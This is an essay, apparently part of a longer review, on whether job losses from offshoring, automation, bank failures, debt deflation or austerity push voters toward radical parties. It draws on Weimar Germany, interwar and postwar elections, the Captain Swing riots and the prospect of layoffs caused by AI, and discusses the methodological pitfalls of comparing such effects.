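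People who read about layoffs caused by offshoring were 14 percentage points more likely to want political leaders to prevent such layoffs than people who read about layoffs caused by bankruptcy. The difference between automation and bankruptcy was 9 points. Reading about offshoring also raised support for leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to use force or ignore rules, by about 5 percent, but reading about automation did not. Neither cause increased demand for political outsiders. Neither increased demand for leaders who listen to the people, perhaps because nearly everyone already wanted such leaders.

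The authoritarian effect is small, and one of the three traits it is based on was a willingness to do whatever it takes to help local people even if this upsets others in the country, which many voters would consider ordinary politics. Answers about an imaginary layoff may also differ from votes after a real one. But all 1,000 employees lost their jobs in every version, so the experiment is clear evidence that the cause of a loss can change people's political response to it.

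In an earlier version, *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini and colleagues argue that offshoring provokes more anger because it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers. Offshoring was more likely to make respondents want a radical leader if they believed that the workers who lost their jobs to it were mostly white. Beliefs about who lost their jobs to automation made no such difference.

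More Americans have lost their jobs to automation than to globalization, but politicians have condemned globalization much more. One reason, which Baccini and colleagues cite from the political scientist Nicole Wu (2022), is that offshoring is easier to see. A whole factory closes and reopens abroad, while robots can take over a few tasks at a time.

People whose jobs are at risk from machines may blame foreigners. In a large American election survey from 2016, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Workers in occupations with a higher estimated risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration. The same pattern held among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face almost no competition from imports.

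The results on trade are better evidence of misplaced blame than those on immigration. A restaurant server does not compete with workers in Mexico but may compete with immigrants at home, so a server who wants less immigration may not be mistaken about the source of the threat. Respondents answered the survey only once, and those in jobs at risk may have disliked trade for other reasons.

In three experiments, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. The results suggest that hostility to trade is not simply due to a lack of information about automation.

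### Who gets the blame for AI

Baccini and colleagues finished their survey in January 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. They still plan to study reactions to AI, according to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026). Magistro, Borwein and colleagues have already compared AI with offshoring in an experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada, reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 percent more jobs in data science. Other scenarios changed these numbers or described offshoring instead.

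*The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) reports average support, on a scale from one to five, of about 4 for retraining, 3.4 for limits on immigration and 3.2 for limits on trade. Regulation ranked second. Among Republicans, immigration limits were the most popular response, at 4.0, although limiting immigration would not stop a company from replacing its staff with software.

These averages don't prove that people blame immigrants for AI, since many Republicans would support immigration limits in any scenario. A later experiment by Wu, also described in the article, is more informative because it measured how a warning about robots changed opinions. Republicans who heard that robots threatened jobs became markedly more hostile to immigrants, while Democrats turned against trade. Each group seems to have blamed something its party already opposed.

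Opinions about AI also follow party lines. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI. Dolan's (2026) *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that the researchers found four distinct sets of beliefs, which matched people's existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt. The survey measured beliefs at one point in time, and real layoffs could change them.

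Politicians' proposals may not match these beliefs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups had different ideas about how AI affects companies, consumers and workers. A party closer to voters' existing beliefs could gain support even if its proposals would not help those voters.

Workers may also find it easier to blame particular people for job losses from AI than for those from factory robots. Few workers could name the maker of the robot that replaced them, but the heads of AI companies are famous, and some predict severe disruption while continuing to build the technology. A 2026 opinion column in Newsday argues that this has made them targets of popular anger. It also describes alliances against AI between left-wing and right-wing American politicians who disagree about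 immigration, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may therefore be able to vote for politicians who blame AI companies, an option that workers replaced by robots in 2016 hardly had.

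## Can the forms of loss be told apart?

The failures of Danatbank and Dresdner Bank reduced cities' incomes by about the same amount but had very different effects on the Nazi vote. Few comparisons are this clear. Most studies examined one kind of loss at a time, and their results are hard to rank because they covered different places, measured losses differently and did not control for the same other losses.

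The table lists the main estimates. A positive figure means the Nazis gained more where the loss was larger. Figures in SD show how much more they gained for each additional SD of the loss.

| Loss | Study | Places | Extra Nazi vote | Other losses held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Stögbauer | 830 localities | 0.79 percent for each 1 percent rise in the unemployment rate | Income per head |
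| A county's own exports | Brey and Facchini | 785 counties | −2.7 points per 100 marks per inhabitant | Exports of the nearest large city |
| Exports of the nearest large city | Brey and Facchini | 785 counties | 1.5 points per 100 marks per inhabitant | The county's own exports |
| Income | Doerr and colleagues | 182 cities | 0.7 points, or 0.11 SD | State austerity |
| Failure of Danatbank | Doerr and colleagues | 196 cities | 2.9 points in exposed cities, or 0.22 SD | State austerity; income in a separate test |
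| City spending | Galofré-Vilà and colleagues | Up to 98 cities | 0.10 to 0.55 SD | Local unemployment and building activity |
| Higher income tax | Galofré-Vilà and colleagues | About 1,000 districts | 0.08 to 0.16 SD; 0.29 SD with the instrument | State wages, unemployment and output |
| Farm debt deflation | Albers and colleagues | Counties | 0.2 SD | Effect persists with income, unemployment and austerity held fixed |

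Stögbauer's figure includes part of the national rise in the Nazi vote, so it can't be compared with the others. Doerr and colleagues compared cities within the same province, which removes differences between state budgets but not between city budgets. The table has no row for the hyperinflation because Galofré-Vilà found no connection between local price rises and the later Nazi vote.

### Comparing standard deviations

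Several of the estimates are close to 0.2 SD, but the size of an SD differs between studies. In Doerr and colleagues' cities, one SD is 6.7 points of Nazi gain between 1930 and July 1932. In Galofré-Vilà and colleagues' cities, it is about 11 points, because they used the level of the Nazi vote across four elections, which partly reflects the party's national growth. An effect of 0.2 SD is therefore about 1.3 points in the first study and 2.2 points in the second.

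The Danatbank estimate must also be converted to the effect of a one-SD change in exposure. The 2.9-point difference between exposed and unexposed cities equals 0.43 SD of the Nazi gain. When about half the cities are exposed, moving from unexposed to exposed is a change of two SDs in exposure, so the effect of one SD is only 0.22 SD of the Nazi gain.

A more serious problem is that an SD measures how unevenly a loss fell, not how large it was. According to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, hourly wages fell by 20.5 percent in the average state, with an SD of 3.3 points because the drop was similar everywhere. The average income tax rate rose by 17.2 percent in the average district, but with an SD of 21.1 points.

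Suppose each percent of lost wages added 0.5 percentage points to the Nazi vote and each percent of extra tax added 0.1 points. Nationally, lower wages would then have added about 10 points and higher taxes less than 2. But an increase of one standard deviation would add only 1.6 points for lost wages and 2.1 points for extra tax, so taxes would rank first in a table of effects per standard deviation.

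The table also leaves out any effect that the whole country shared, and Doerr and colleagues acknowledge that the bank crisis may have had one. In May 1932 the Nazis' main newspaper described the summer crisis of 1931 as the turning point in the party's support among the middle class. A party newspaper is weak evidence, but comparing cities cannot disprove its claim.

### Holding another loss fixed

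The losses also caused one another. When cities' exports fell, workers there bought less food, which left farmers with less money to pay their debts. Ettmeier and colleagues estimate that an austerity decree raised unemployment for more than two years, with the largest effect after 13 months. Prices also stayed below their usual path for over two years, which made debts harder to repay.

Researchers often try to isolate the effect of one form of loss by holding the others fixed, but this can remove part of that effect. The table below shows three invented towns.

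| Town | Spending cuts | Unemployment rate | Rise in the extremist vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 20% | 15 points |
| B | Heavy | 24% | 20 points |
| C | None | 24% | 17 points |

Towns A and B were alike until B's cuts raised its unemployment rate by 4 points. Town C made no cuts, but a factory closure raised its unemployment rate by the same amount. Comparing B with A shows that the cuts added 5 points to the extremist vote. A regression that holds unemployment fixed in effect compares B with C, and reports 3 points. The other 2 points came through unemployment, with each extra point of unemployment adding half a point to the vote:

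$$5 = 3 + (4 \times 0.5)$$

Both figures are correct. A finance minister deciding whether to make the cuts needs the 5-point figure. If the government has already decided to make them but can create enough jobs to keep unemployment from rising, the 3-point figure is the relevant one. Reporting the 3 points as the whole effect of the cuts is a mistake known as over-controlling.

In Weimar, unemployment was both a cause and a result of local cuts, so researchers risk an error whether they hold it fixed or ignore it.

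A researcher with a good instrument can estimate the total effect without controlling for unemployment. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues controlled for it even when they used their instrument, so their estimates are more like the 3 points than the 5. The estimates still include some of the effect that runs through unemployment, because the unemployment data were imperfect. For the 1932 elections they used figures from 1931, when that year's decrees had not yet had their full effect on jobs, and for districts they had only state figures.

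The missing part could be large. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ettmeier and colleagues estimate a fiscal multiplier of 1.9 over two years, far above Ritschl's estimates. Including the missing part could either raise or lower the effect on the Nazi vote. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that higher unemployment tended to go with more Nazi votes in cities and, less certainly, with fewer in districts.

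Researchers who study AI will face the same difficulty. If layoffs caused by AI reduce tax revenue and a government responds by cutting benefits, a study that holds benefits fixed will leave out the votes that AI changed through those cuts.

### Different places and different years

The 209 cities that Doerr and colleagues studied had nearly 20 million inhabitants, less than a third of Germany's population, and few of those people were farmers with mortgages. The debt estimate is about the countryside. The Nazis were also weaker in large cities. In July 1932 they averaged 33.5 percent of the vote in the 67 cities for which Galofré-Vilà and colleagues give averages, compared with 37.3 percent nationally.

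A study's result can reverse depending on which places it covers. The trade collapse had opposite effects in industrial and farming counties, so an average of the two would not describe either kind of county.

The estimates also cover different periods. Those for Danatbank and austerity start from the election of September 1930. By then the Nazis had already gained 15.7 of the 34.7 percentage points they would gain between 1928 and July 1932, so these estimates cannot explain the first part of the party's rise. The debt estimate covers 1928 to 1932.

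### Why the shares do not add up

The Nazi gains are hard to divide among their causes by adding up the separate estimates, partly because each estimate is a share of something different. Danatbank's 2.9 points equal 17 percent of the average gain, but they apply only to the 46 percent of cities that were exposed. Averaged over all the cities, the local effect is about 1.3 points, or 8 percent of the gain. The 8 points that Albers and colleagues (2024) attributed to debt deflation are points of the rural vote.

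Even shares of the same total may not add up to 100 percent, because one loss can make another more harmful. In an invented farm district where prices fall and farmers are in debt, the Nazis gain 10 points. They would have gained 4 points with falling prices alone, 2 with debt alone, and none with neither. Removing the debts would have reduced the gain by 6 points, and preventing the fall in prices would have reduced it by 8. One researcher could correctly attribute 60 percent of the gain to debt while another correctly attributed 80 percent to falling prices.

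The sum can also be too small. If either problem alone would have produced the full 10 points, removing just one would change nothing, so each researcher would report an effect of zero.

Causes did combine in Weimar, where Danatbank's failure helped the Nazis most in cities with a history of antisemitism. Brey and Facchini similarly found that the cities' lost exports helped the Nazis most in farming regions where Jewish middlemen had a larger role in trade.

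### What "necessary" means

In 2024, Albers and colleagues called debt deflation a necessary condition for the Nazis' rise to parliamentary power, and in 2026 they qualified this with "plausibly". The claim is that without debt deflation, and with everything else the same, the Nazis would not have risen to parliamentary power.

This does not mean that debt deflation was enough by itself or the largest cause. Several causes can be necessary at once, especially for a majority as narrow as the one the Nazis and Communists together held in July 1932. It is also hard to imagine removing only debt deflation, because without falling prices, German banks, tax revenue and employment would have been in better shape too.

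### Deciding an election and explaining a vote

The political scientist Yotam Margalit makes a related distinction in *Economic causes of populism*. A factor has "outcome significance" if it changes who wins, and "explanatory significance" if it accounts for much of the winner's support. Economic insecurity caused by globalization may have moved enough votes to decide the Brexit referendum, since the margin was less than four points, but it would not explain most of the 52 percent vote for Leave. Margalit also gives the example of Donald Trump's victory in 2016, citing estimates by Autor and colleagues that if Chinese imports had risen half as much, Trump's margin in Pennsylvania would have been 1.7 points smaller and he would have lost the state.

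Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, concludes that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of support for populists. He thinks long-term social changes, such as growing ethnic diversity and wider access to higher education, matter more. He adds that people who are unhappy about social change may become more discontented with the economy as a result. When a survey links economic discontent to populist votes, the discontent could therefore be an effect rather than a cause.

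The distinction is useful for Weimar, where debt deflation could have given extremist parties their majority while explaining only a small part of their vote. Margalit's conclusion that economic causes are modest is less secure, because it relies largely on comparisons between places and on how well economic circumstances predict individual votes, and both methods miss effects that everyone shares. A loss with a small effect can still decide a close election, so a government may have good reason to prevent it even if most of the radical vote has other causes.

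### A rough ranking

The most reliable comparisons are between losses in the same study. In the cities Doerr and colleagues studied, exposure to Danatbank had about twice the effect of lost income on the Nazi vote, measured in standard deviations. If the bank's failure had influenced votes only by lowering incomes, a 10-point fall in income due to the failure would have added 3.7 points to the Nazi vote, while a 10-point fall in income in general added only 0.4 points. The income data are imprecise, which probably makes income look less important than it was, but this is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

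Debts that outgrew incomes, the failure of Danatbank and austerity all seem to have helped the Nazis. Lost income by itself probably helped them less. The party gained less in industrial places that lost exports, and a comparison of cities found no lasting effect from the hyperinflation. The evidence for the direction of these effects is fairly good, though weaker for income than for debt or the bank failure. The estimates for debt, the bank failure and austerity overlap too much to show which mattered most.

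This ranking applies only to the Nazi vote, and unemployment would probably rank higher if the table included Communist votes. The ranking also depends on what the Nazis offered. They promised farmers minimum prices and a halt to foreclosures, but had much less to offer clerks who lost their jobs. A party with other promises would have gained from other losses, so there is little reason to expect the same order if AI causes the losses.

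## Sudden loss, slow decline and long depression

Cities that depended on Danatbank lost jobs within about a year of its failure, while farmers' debts had been growing since 1924. Speed may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between forms of loss. This matters for AI because a government that can't stop machines from taking over a job may still be able to slow the change.

### Spreading a loss over time

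Pace is hard to study separately from the size of a loss, how long it lasts and whether people expected it. Suppose two towns each earn 100 million euros a year. The first town's income falls by 20 million in one year and stays at 80 million. The second's falls by 2 million a year for ten years and also ends at 80 million. Over the decade, the first town loses a total of 200 million euros and the second loses 110 million.

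If the first town radicalizes more, the reason could be the speed of its loss or the extra 90 million it lost. If it recovered after five and a half years, the totals would be equal, but the towns would then differ in how long they stayed poor. Sudden losses also tend to be unexpected, so it is easy to confuse the effects of speed with those of surprise.

Pace can also change who bears a loss. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000,000 people, 4 percent of whom leave voluntarily each year to retire or do something else. Employers now cut 400,000 jobs and hire nobody while they do so. If they take ten years, they cut 40,000 jobs a year. In the first year exactly 40,000 people leave by choice, so nobody loses a job against their will. In the second year, 4 percent of the remaining 960,000 is only 38,400, so employers must dismiss 1,600. The number of dismissals grows by 1,600 every year:

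$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 1{,}600\,(t-1) = 72{,}000$$

If employers make the same cuts in two years, voluntary departures cover far fewer of them.

| | Cuts over ten years | Cuts over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut per year | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Voluntary departures during the cuts | 328,000 | 72,000 |
| Dismissals | 72,000 | 328,000 |
| New people hired over the whole decade | 0 | 192,000 |

The last row assumes that employers resume replacing workers who leave after the cuts are over. With 600,000 jobs left, that means 24,000 openings a year for eight years. The slower path saves 256,000 people from dismissal, but it eliminates 192,000 openings, most of which would probably have gone to young people.

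A graduate who trained as a translator and never finds a first job gets no layoff notice, so a study of layoff notices, such as Dehdari's in Sweden, would not include her. She may never learn whether software eliminated the job she would have had. She may be less likely than a dismissed worker to blame anyone, or she may resent older people who kept their jobs.

### Three theories of why speed matters

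The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the speed of a change can matter as much as its direction. His main example was enclosure in Tudor England, when landlords turned fields and common land into sheep pasture and drove villagers out. Polanyi thought the Crown could not have stopped enclosure but, by slowing it, gave displaced people time to find other work, some of it in the growing wool trade.

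The argument holds only if new work appears in the meantime and displaced people can do it. If neither is true, a delay only postpones the harm. Polanyi also credited the Crown with helping the victims, so that help may explain some of the benefit he attributed to a slower pace.

The political scientist James C. Davies proposed in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. People still expect their lives to improve while their conditions get worse, and the gap becomes intolerable. The theory is called the J-curve because a graph of rising and then falling fortunes looks like a tilted letter J. Davies's cases included the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

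Davies's theory seems to fit Germany, where the slump followed several good years. It fits German farmers poorly, though, since many of them had been running up debts even in the good years. Davies also chose revolutions that had happened and looked for a reversal before them, so his cases cannot show how often a reversal occurs without a revolution. The United States had a boom in the 1920s and a comparable slump, but its democracy survived.

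A third theory predicts how individual voters will behave. Panunzi, Pavoni and Tabellini (2024), in *Economic Shocks and Populism*, start from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A voter compares what she can consume, $c$, with a reference point, $x$, which is roughly what she expected. Panunzi and colleagues write her satisfaction as

$$c + \mu(c - x)$$

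where $\mu$ is zero if she has at least what she expected and negative if she has less. They assume that each further euro of shortfall hurts less than the one before. Someone far below her reference point then has little to fear from falling further and much to gain from catching up, so she accepts gambles that other people refuse.

As an invented example, let $\mu(d) = 2d + 0.05d^2$ for a shortfall $d$, with all amounts in thousands of euros. A moderate candidate would leave a voter with 20 for certain. A radical candidate would leave her with 27 or 11, each equally likely. The table shows her average satisfaction.

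| What the voter expected | Moderate candidate | Radical candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 12.0 |

The two voters face the same choice and differ only in what they expected. The one who expected 30,000 euros prefers the radical, even though the radical would leave her 1,000 euros poorer on average. The one who expected 20,000 euros prefers the moderate.

The theory holds only if radical parties are a real gamble. Panunzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Political Implications of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, using 27 periods of populist government in 18 countries. They compared each with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path beforehand. Under populist governments, income per head was about 9 percent lower by the end and its growth fluctuated about 20 percent more. In German survey data, people disappointed by their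 income were more willing to take risks and more likely to support populists.

These findings fit the theory, but people may support a radical party for other reasons. An indebted farmer in 1932 may have seen the Nazis' promise to halt foreclosures as protection and another year of Brüning's policies as the greater risk. Populists also often take office after financial crises, and comparing their countries with others may not remove every lasting effect of the crisis. Panunzi and colleagues limit their 2026 theory to right-wing populists, who attract both people in financial difficulty and people with high incomes.

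In this theory, the speed of a loss matters only through people's expectations. If a voter expects to earn what she earned last year, losing 10,000 euros of annual income at once puts her 10,000 below her reference point, while losing it evenly over ten years never puts her more than 1,000 below. But if she expects to live as well as her parents did, she ends up 10,000 short either way. The effect of a sudden loss should also fade as people get used to having less.

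### After a financial crisis

Far-right gains after financial crises tend to fade. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected the results of 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014, and classified far-right and far-left parties from 1919 onwards. Their far-right category includes both extremist parties, such as the Nazis, and today's radical right. On average, far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a banking crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after, while the far left gained little.

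Banking crises usually come with recessions, so Funke and colleagues compared them with recessions that had no banking crisis. They estimated

$$\Delta_h y_i = \alpha_i + \theta_F F_i + \theta_N N_i + \text{controls} + u_i$$

where $\Delta_h y_i$ is the change in the far-right vote in country $i$ over the $h$ years after output peaked. $F_i$ is 1 if the recession came with a financial crisis, and $N_i$ is 1 if it did not. The controls include economic growth and inflation. They then repeated the exercise with only the most severe non-financial recessions, which they call "macro disasters".

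The table gives the estimated rise in the far-right vote in log points. For small changes, log points are about equal to the percentage increase over the party's earlier vote, but a rise of 36 log points is an increase of 43 percent.

| Elections | Years after the peak | Financial crisis | Other recession | Non-financial disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1938 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| 1919–1938 | 5 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
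| 1950–2014 | 2 | 23 | 8 | −1 |
| 1950–2014 | 5 | 36 | 9 | 29 |

Funke and colleagues find that far-right parties' share of the vote rises by about 30 percent in the five years after a financial crisis. A party with 6 percent of the vote would rise to about 8 percent, an increase far smaller than the one in Germany.

They also conclude that other recessions, even severe ones, do not have similar effects. Since 1950, the evidence for this is good for ordinary recessions but weaker for severe ones. The estimated effect of severe recessions after five years is nearly as large as that of financial crises, but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Between the wars, the far right made substantial gains after every kind of recession, and the differences between the kinds could be due to chance. The evidence that financial crises are especially dangerous is therefore clearest for the years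 since 1950, the period least like Weimar.

The severe recessions also provide some evidence about pace. Funke and colleagues selected them because income per head fell faster each year than in the average financial crisis; the average fall in these recessions was 5.8 percent a year. Yet in elections since 1950, the far right had gained 5 log points four years after the peak, compared with 28 after financial crises. This suggests that the speed of a country's decline is not what matters most.

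This suggests that something other than a rapid fall in output makes financial crises dangerous. Funke and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Voters may think a financial crisis was avoidable and blame politicians for it. They may also resent bank bailouts. Finally, conflicts between lenders and borrowers may be more bitter. The first and third reasons fit what happened with Danatbank and the farm debts. Speed could still matter to households, because a bank closure can cut people off from their savings in a day, long before national output falls.

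The far-right gain was largest about five years after the peak. After the eighth year it was no longer clearly different from zero, and by the tenth it had fallen by about half. The gain built up slowly partly because vote shares change only at elections. Local effects can last longer. In Hungary, the effect of foreign-currency loans was still visible in 2018.

Even a temporary rise in support for an extremist party can do permanent damage if the party takes power before that support fades. Hitler became chancellor eighteen months after the German banks closed.

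### Several bad years

De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. They looked at parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, and compared the vote for those on the far right (which they call fascist for short) with economic growth over the previous one, two and three years.

De Bromhead and colleagues found no reliable connection between growth over one or two years and the fascist vote once they allowed for other influences, but they did find one for growth over three, four or five years. They conclude that societies can usually withstand even a large single shock, but that some people turn to extreme solutions when bad news continues and they stop expecting things to improve.

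This interpretation is plausible, but a three-year total does not measure how long a slump lasted. A country whose output falls by 15 percent in one year and then stays level has about the same three-year growth as one whose output falls by 5 percent in each of three years. De Bromhead and colleagues tested one period at a time, so their results do not show whether voters in the two countries would behave differently. The results do show that the most recent year's growth is a poor guide to the fascist vote, perhaps only because it leaves out most of a long slump.

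The effect of growth was also modest. In countries where fascist parties already had some votes, the fascist vote was 1.75 percentage points higher when three-year growth was one standard deviation, or about 13 points, lower. Germany's output grew by about 18 percent in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16 percent in the three years to 1932. By this estimate, that change would add 4.7 points to the far-right vote. The actual increase was 40 points by the paper's count, which includes the nationalist DNVP in 1932 but not in 1928.

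Growth had a larger effect on the fascist vote in countries that had not been democracies before 1914, and almost none in countries with a longer democratic history. In the first group, the same deterioration would add 7.8 points, about 40 percent of the German increase if the count includes the DNVP and the more moderate DVP in both years.

After 1929 the fascist vote also rose more in countries that had lost the First World War, by over 8 percentage points even leaving out Germany, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. It rose by 7.5 points where fascists already had seats in parliament and by 1.3 points where they did not. Electoral rules that kept small parties out of parliament seem to have reduced the fascist vote, though this result is less certain. Many countries had several of these conditions at once, and 28 countries are too few to separate their effects well.

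De Bromhead and colleagues found no effect of economic growth on the Communist vote across countries. Germany was something of an exception, since unemployed people there turned to the Communists in large numbers.

Most of today's rich countries have been democracies for much longer than Germany had in 1932. If the interwar pattern still holds, a few bad years caused by AI would be less dangerous to them than the Depression was to Weimar. But many of their parliaments already include radical right parties that could gain from a slump.

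### Regions that fall behind for decades

Slow decline can also help radical parties. In *The geography of EU discontent*, Dijkstra, Poelman and Rodríguez-Pose (2019) compared the vote for parties opposed to European integration across 63,417 districts of the European Union, using national elections between 2013 and 2018. These parties included UKIP in Britain and the Lega in Italy. Many belong to the radical right, but opposing the EU does not make a party extremist.

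These parties won more votes in districts of regions where income per head had grown more slowly since 2000, and where industry's share of jobs had shrunk. Among regions with the same growth, richer ones were more opposed to the EU. Dijkstra and colleagues give the example of northern Italy, which is still wealthy but has long been losing ground, and where the Lega did well in 2018. Low income alone therefore does not explain the pattern, and people may be comparing their region with its own past.

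Most regions where total employment or population had fallen did not follow this pattern, and were if anything less likely to vote for anti-EU parties. One explanation Dijkstra and colleagues suggest is that governments had created public jobs in struggling places, which kept employment up while the economy stagnated.

The evidence is less precise than the number of districts suggests, because the growth figures are regional and many districts share the same figure. The main results held when Dijkstra and colleagues compared regions instead. It is harder to be sure whether the decline or the voting patterns came first. They tried to isolate the effect of decline by using fertility rates as an instrument, which assumes that fertility is related to voting only through decline. That is doubtful, since religious belief, for example, could influence both fertility and voting.

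Their measure of long-term decline also covers 2000 to 2014, which includes the financial crisis. A region that boomed until 2008 and then collapsed could have the same average growth as one that stagnated throughout. Some of the apparent effect of slow decline may therefore come from a sudden shock.

*Long-term decline of regions and the rise of populism* (Greve, Fritsch and Wyrwich, 2023) found that right-wing populist parties do well in German regions whose prosperity has been declining relative to other regions for longer than a human lifetime. No current residents could remember their region at its peak, so their votes can't simply be a reaction to a loss they experienced themselves.

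Parents may pass on a sense that the region used to matter, or the decline may have left behind closed schools and empty shops that people see every day. Or the people most likely to vote for mainstream parties may have moved away. These explanations would call for different policies, but a correlation between decline and votes cannot show which is correct.

Loss aversion explains political extremism in slowly declining regions only if people compare their lives with a standard set long ago or with richer regions nearby. If expectations always adjusted within a few years, such a slow decline would disappoint hardly anyone.

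### When people can move away

Decades of cheap grain imports did not radicalize the Prussian countryside. Bräuer and Kersting attribute this to migration. If a district of 1,000 people earns 500,000 marks a year and loses a tenth of that, average income drops from 500 to 450 marks. But if 100 people leave, the remaining 900 still earn an average of 500.

In *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting describe the migrants moving to booming cities, which sped up Prussia's shift away from farming. This is close to what Polanyi hoped for, because new work was available while the old work disappeared. Bräuer and Kersting conclude that the lasting damage from today's trade shocks depends on how easily workers can move and is not an inevitable result of globalization.

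A comparison of rural counties could miss some of the political effect, though. People who moved to Berlin voted there, so any radicalization among them would show up in Berlin's results. The migrants may also have been the people most likely to protest if they had stayed.

Prussia and Europe's declining regions together suggest that a slow pace of decline is not enough to keep voters from turning to anti-establishment parties. Both declines took decades, but slower growth went with more votes for such parties only in the European regions. Likely reasons for the difference are people's chances of leaving and the choice of parties, which was very different in the two periods.

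### The same loss at different speeds

There is little evidence that speed itself matters. None of these studies compares places that lost the same amount at different speeds. Funke and colleagues come closest. In the severe recessions they studied, a faster fall in output did not bring larger far-right gains. Research on import competition has the same limitation when it relates votes to total import growth over several years.

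Researchers could begin by including both the total loss and the worst single year in one equation:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha + \beta S_i + \gamma M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta V_i$ is the change in the extremist vote in country $i$, $S_i$ is the total fall in output over three years and $M_i$ is the largest fall in any one of those years. If two countries each lose 15 percent, one in a single year and the other in three equal yearly steps, $S_i$ is 15 for both, while $M_i$ is 15 for the first and 5 for the second. A positive $\gamma$ would mean that concentrating the same loss in one year raises the extremist vote. The interwar data might be too limited to give a clear answer, since countries whose economies collapsed quickly often had banking crises as well.

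AI could eventually allow a better test. Two similar countries might each lose 40 percent of their call-center jobs, one in two years because companies can dismiss staff freely and the other in eight because the law slows dismissals. Researchers could then compare how the workers in each country vote. They would also need to follow the young people who would once have taken those jobs.

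## Losing a trade and its standing to machines

Many people who lose a trade to machines lose some money and some standing, but a worker can lose one without losing much of the other. A typesetter who finds warehouse work at his old wage has lost only standing, while a farm laborer whose employer buys a machine to do his winter work has lost money but perhaps not much standing. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) describes how power looms reduced British hand-loom weavers' incomes to bare subsistence. In Northamptonshire, where the local cloth trade could not compete with the new factories, former weavers became farm laborers for much less than weavers had once earned.

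It is therefore hard to tell whether lost money or lost standing changes people's politics. This matters for AI because a government can replace lost pay more easily than lost standing.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

Threshing by hand, which loosens grain from its husks, once provided English farm laborers with up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised each worker's output about fivefold. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and more farmers bought them. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot. The riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. The unrest became known as the Captain Swing riots, after the fictitious leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

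In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines had caused the riots. They located machines through newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no known machine and in 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for the spread of machines. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and British farmers grew wheat more often on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many known machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type made no difference to unrest before 1830, which supports the method.

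Each extra machine in the data led to an estimated 6.5 more riots. This is probably too high, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots and most machines are missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records captured about 11 percent of machines on every type of soil, there were about nine machines for each one recorded. By this rough calculation, each machine led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still more than twice the parish average.

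Besides the machines, the poor harvest of 1830 and news of revolutions in France and Belgium contributed to the riots. In an article from the American Economic Association, Voth compares them to a wildfire, which needs both dry wood and a match.

The link between machines and riots also depended on whether laborers had other ways to earn a living. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town as in the other half, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers had kept cows and sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on parts of the sample. The results fit what happened in Prussia, where people who could leave for growing cities did not radicalize.

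Riots are a poor guide to votes, however. A few dozen people can start a riot but hardly affect a party's vote share. The laborers could also attack the machine itself, while a voter has to find a party that offers a remedy. Most of the people who broke machines had no vote, as Frey and colleagues point out, so they had few other ways to protest. The riots are still good evidence that losing income to a machine can make people angry enough to risk a death sentence, which 252 of them received.

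The loss was also unusually harsh. Threshing was the main source of income for much of the workforce for several months a year, and the machines created no better jobs, since horses, women and boys operated them. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with recent technological change, which has mostly been gradual and has affected small groups such as telephone operators. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that, for decades after the riots, farmers in the affected areas adopted less new technology and inventors there patented less, but the 2020 article does not repeat this claim.

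### Robots and the radical right

Workers who lose out to machines today can vote. The main studies of how they vote are about industrial robots, which weld, assemble and pack goods. The data in these studies end in 2015 or 2016, which is long ago by the standards of AI, and most of the workers studied had factory jobs.

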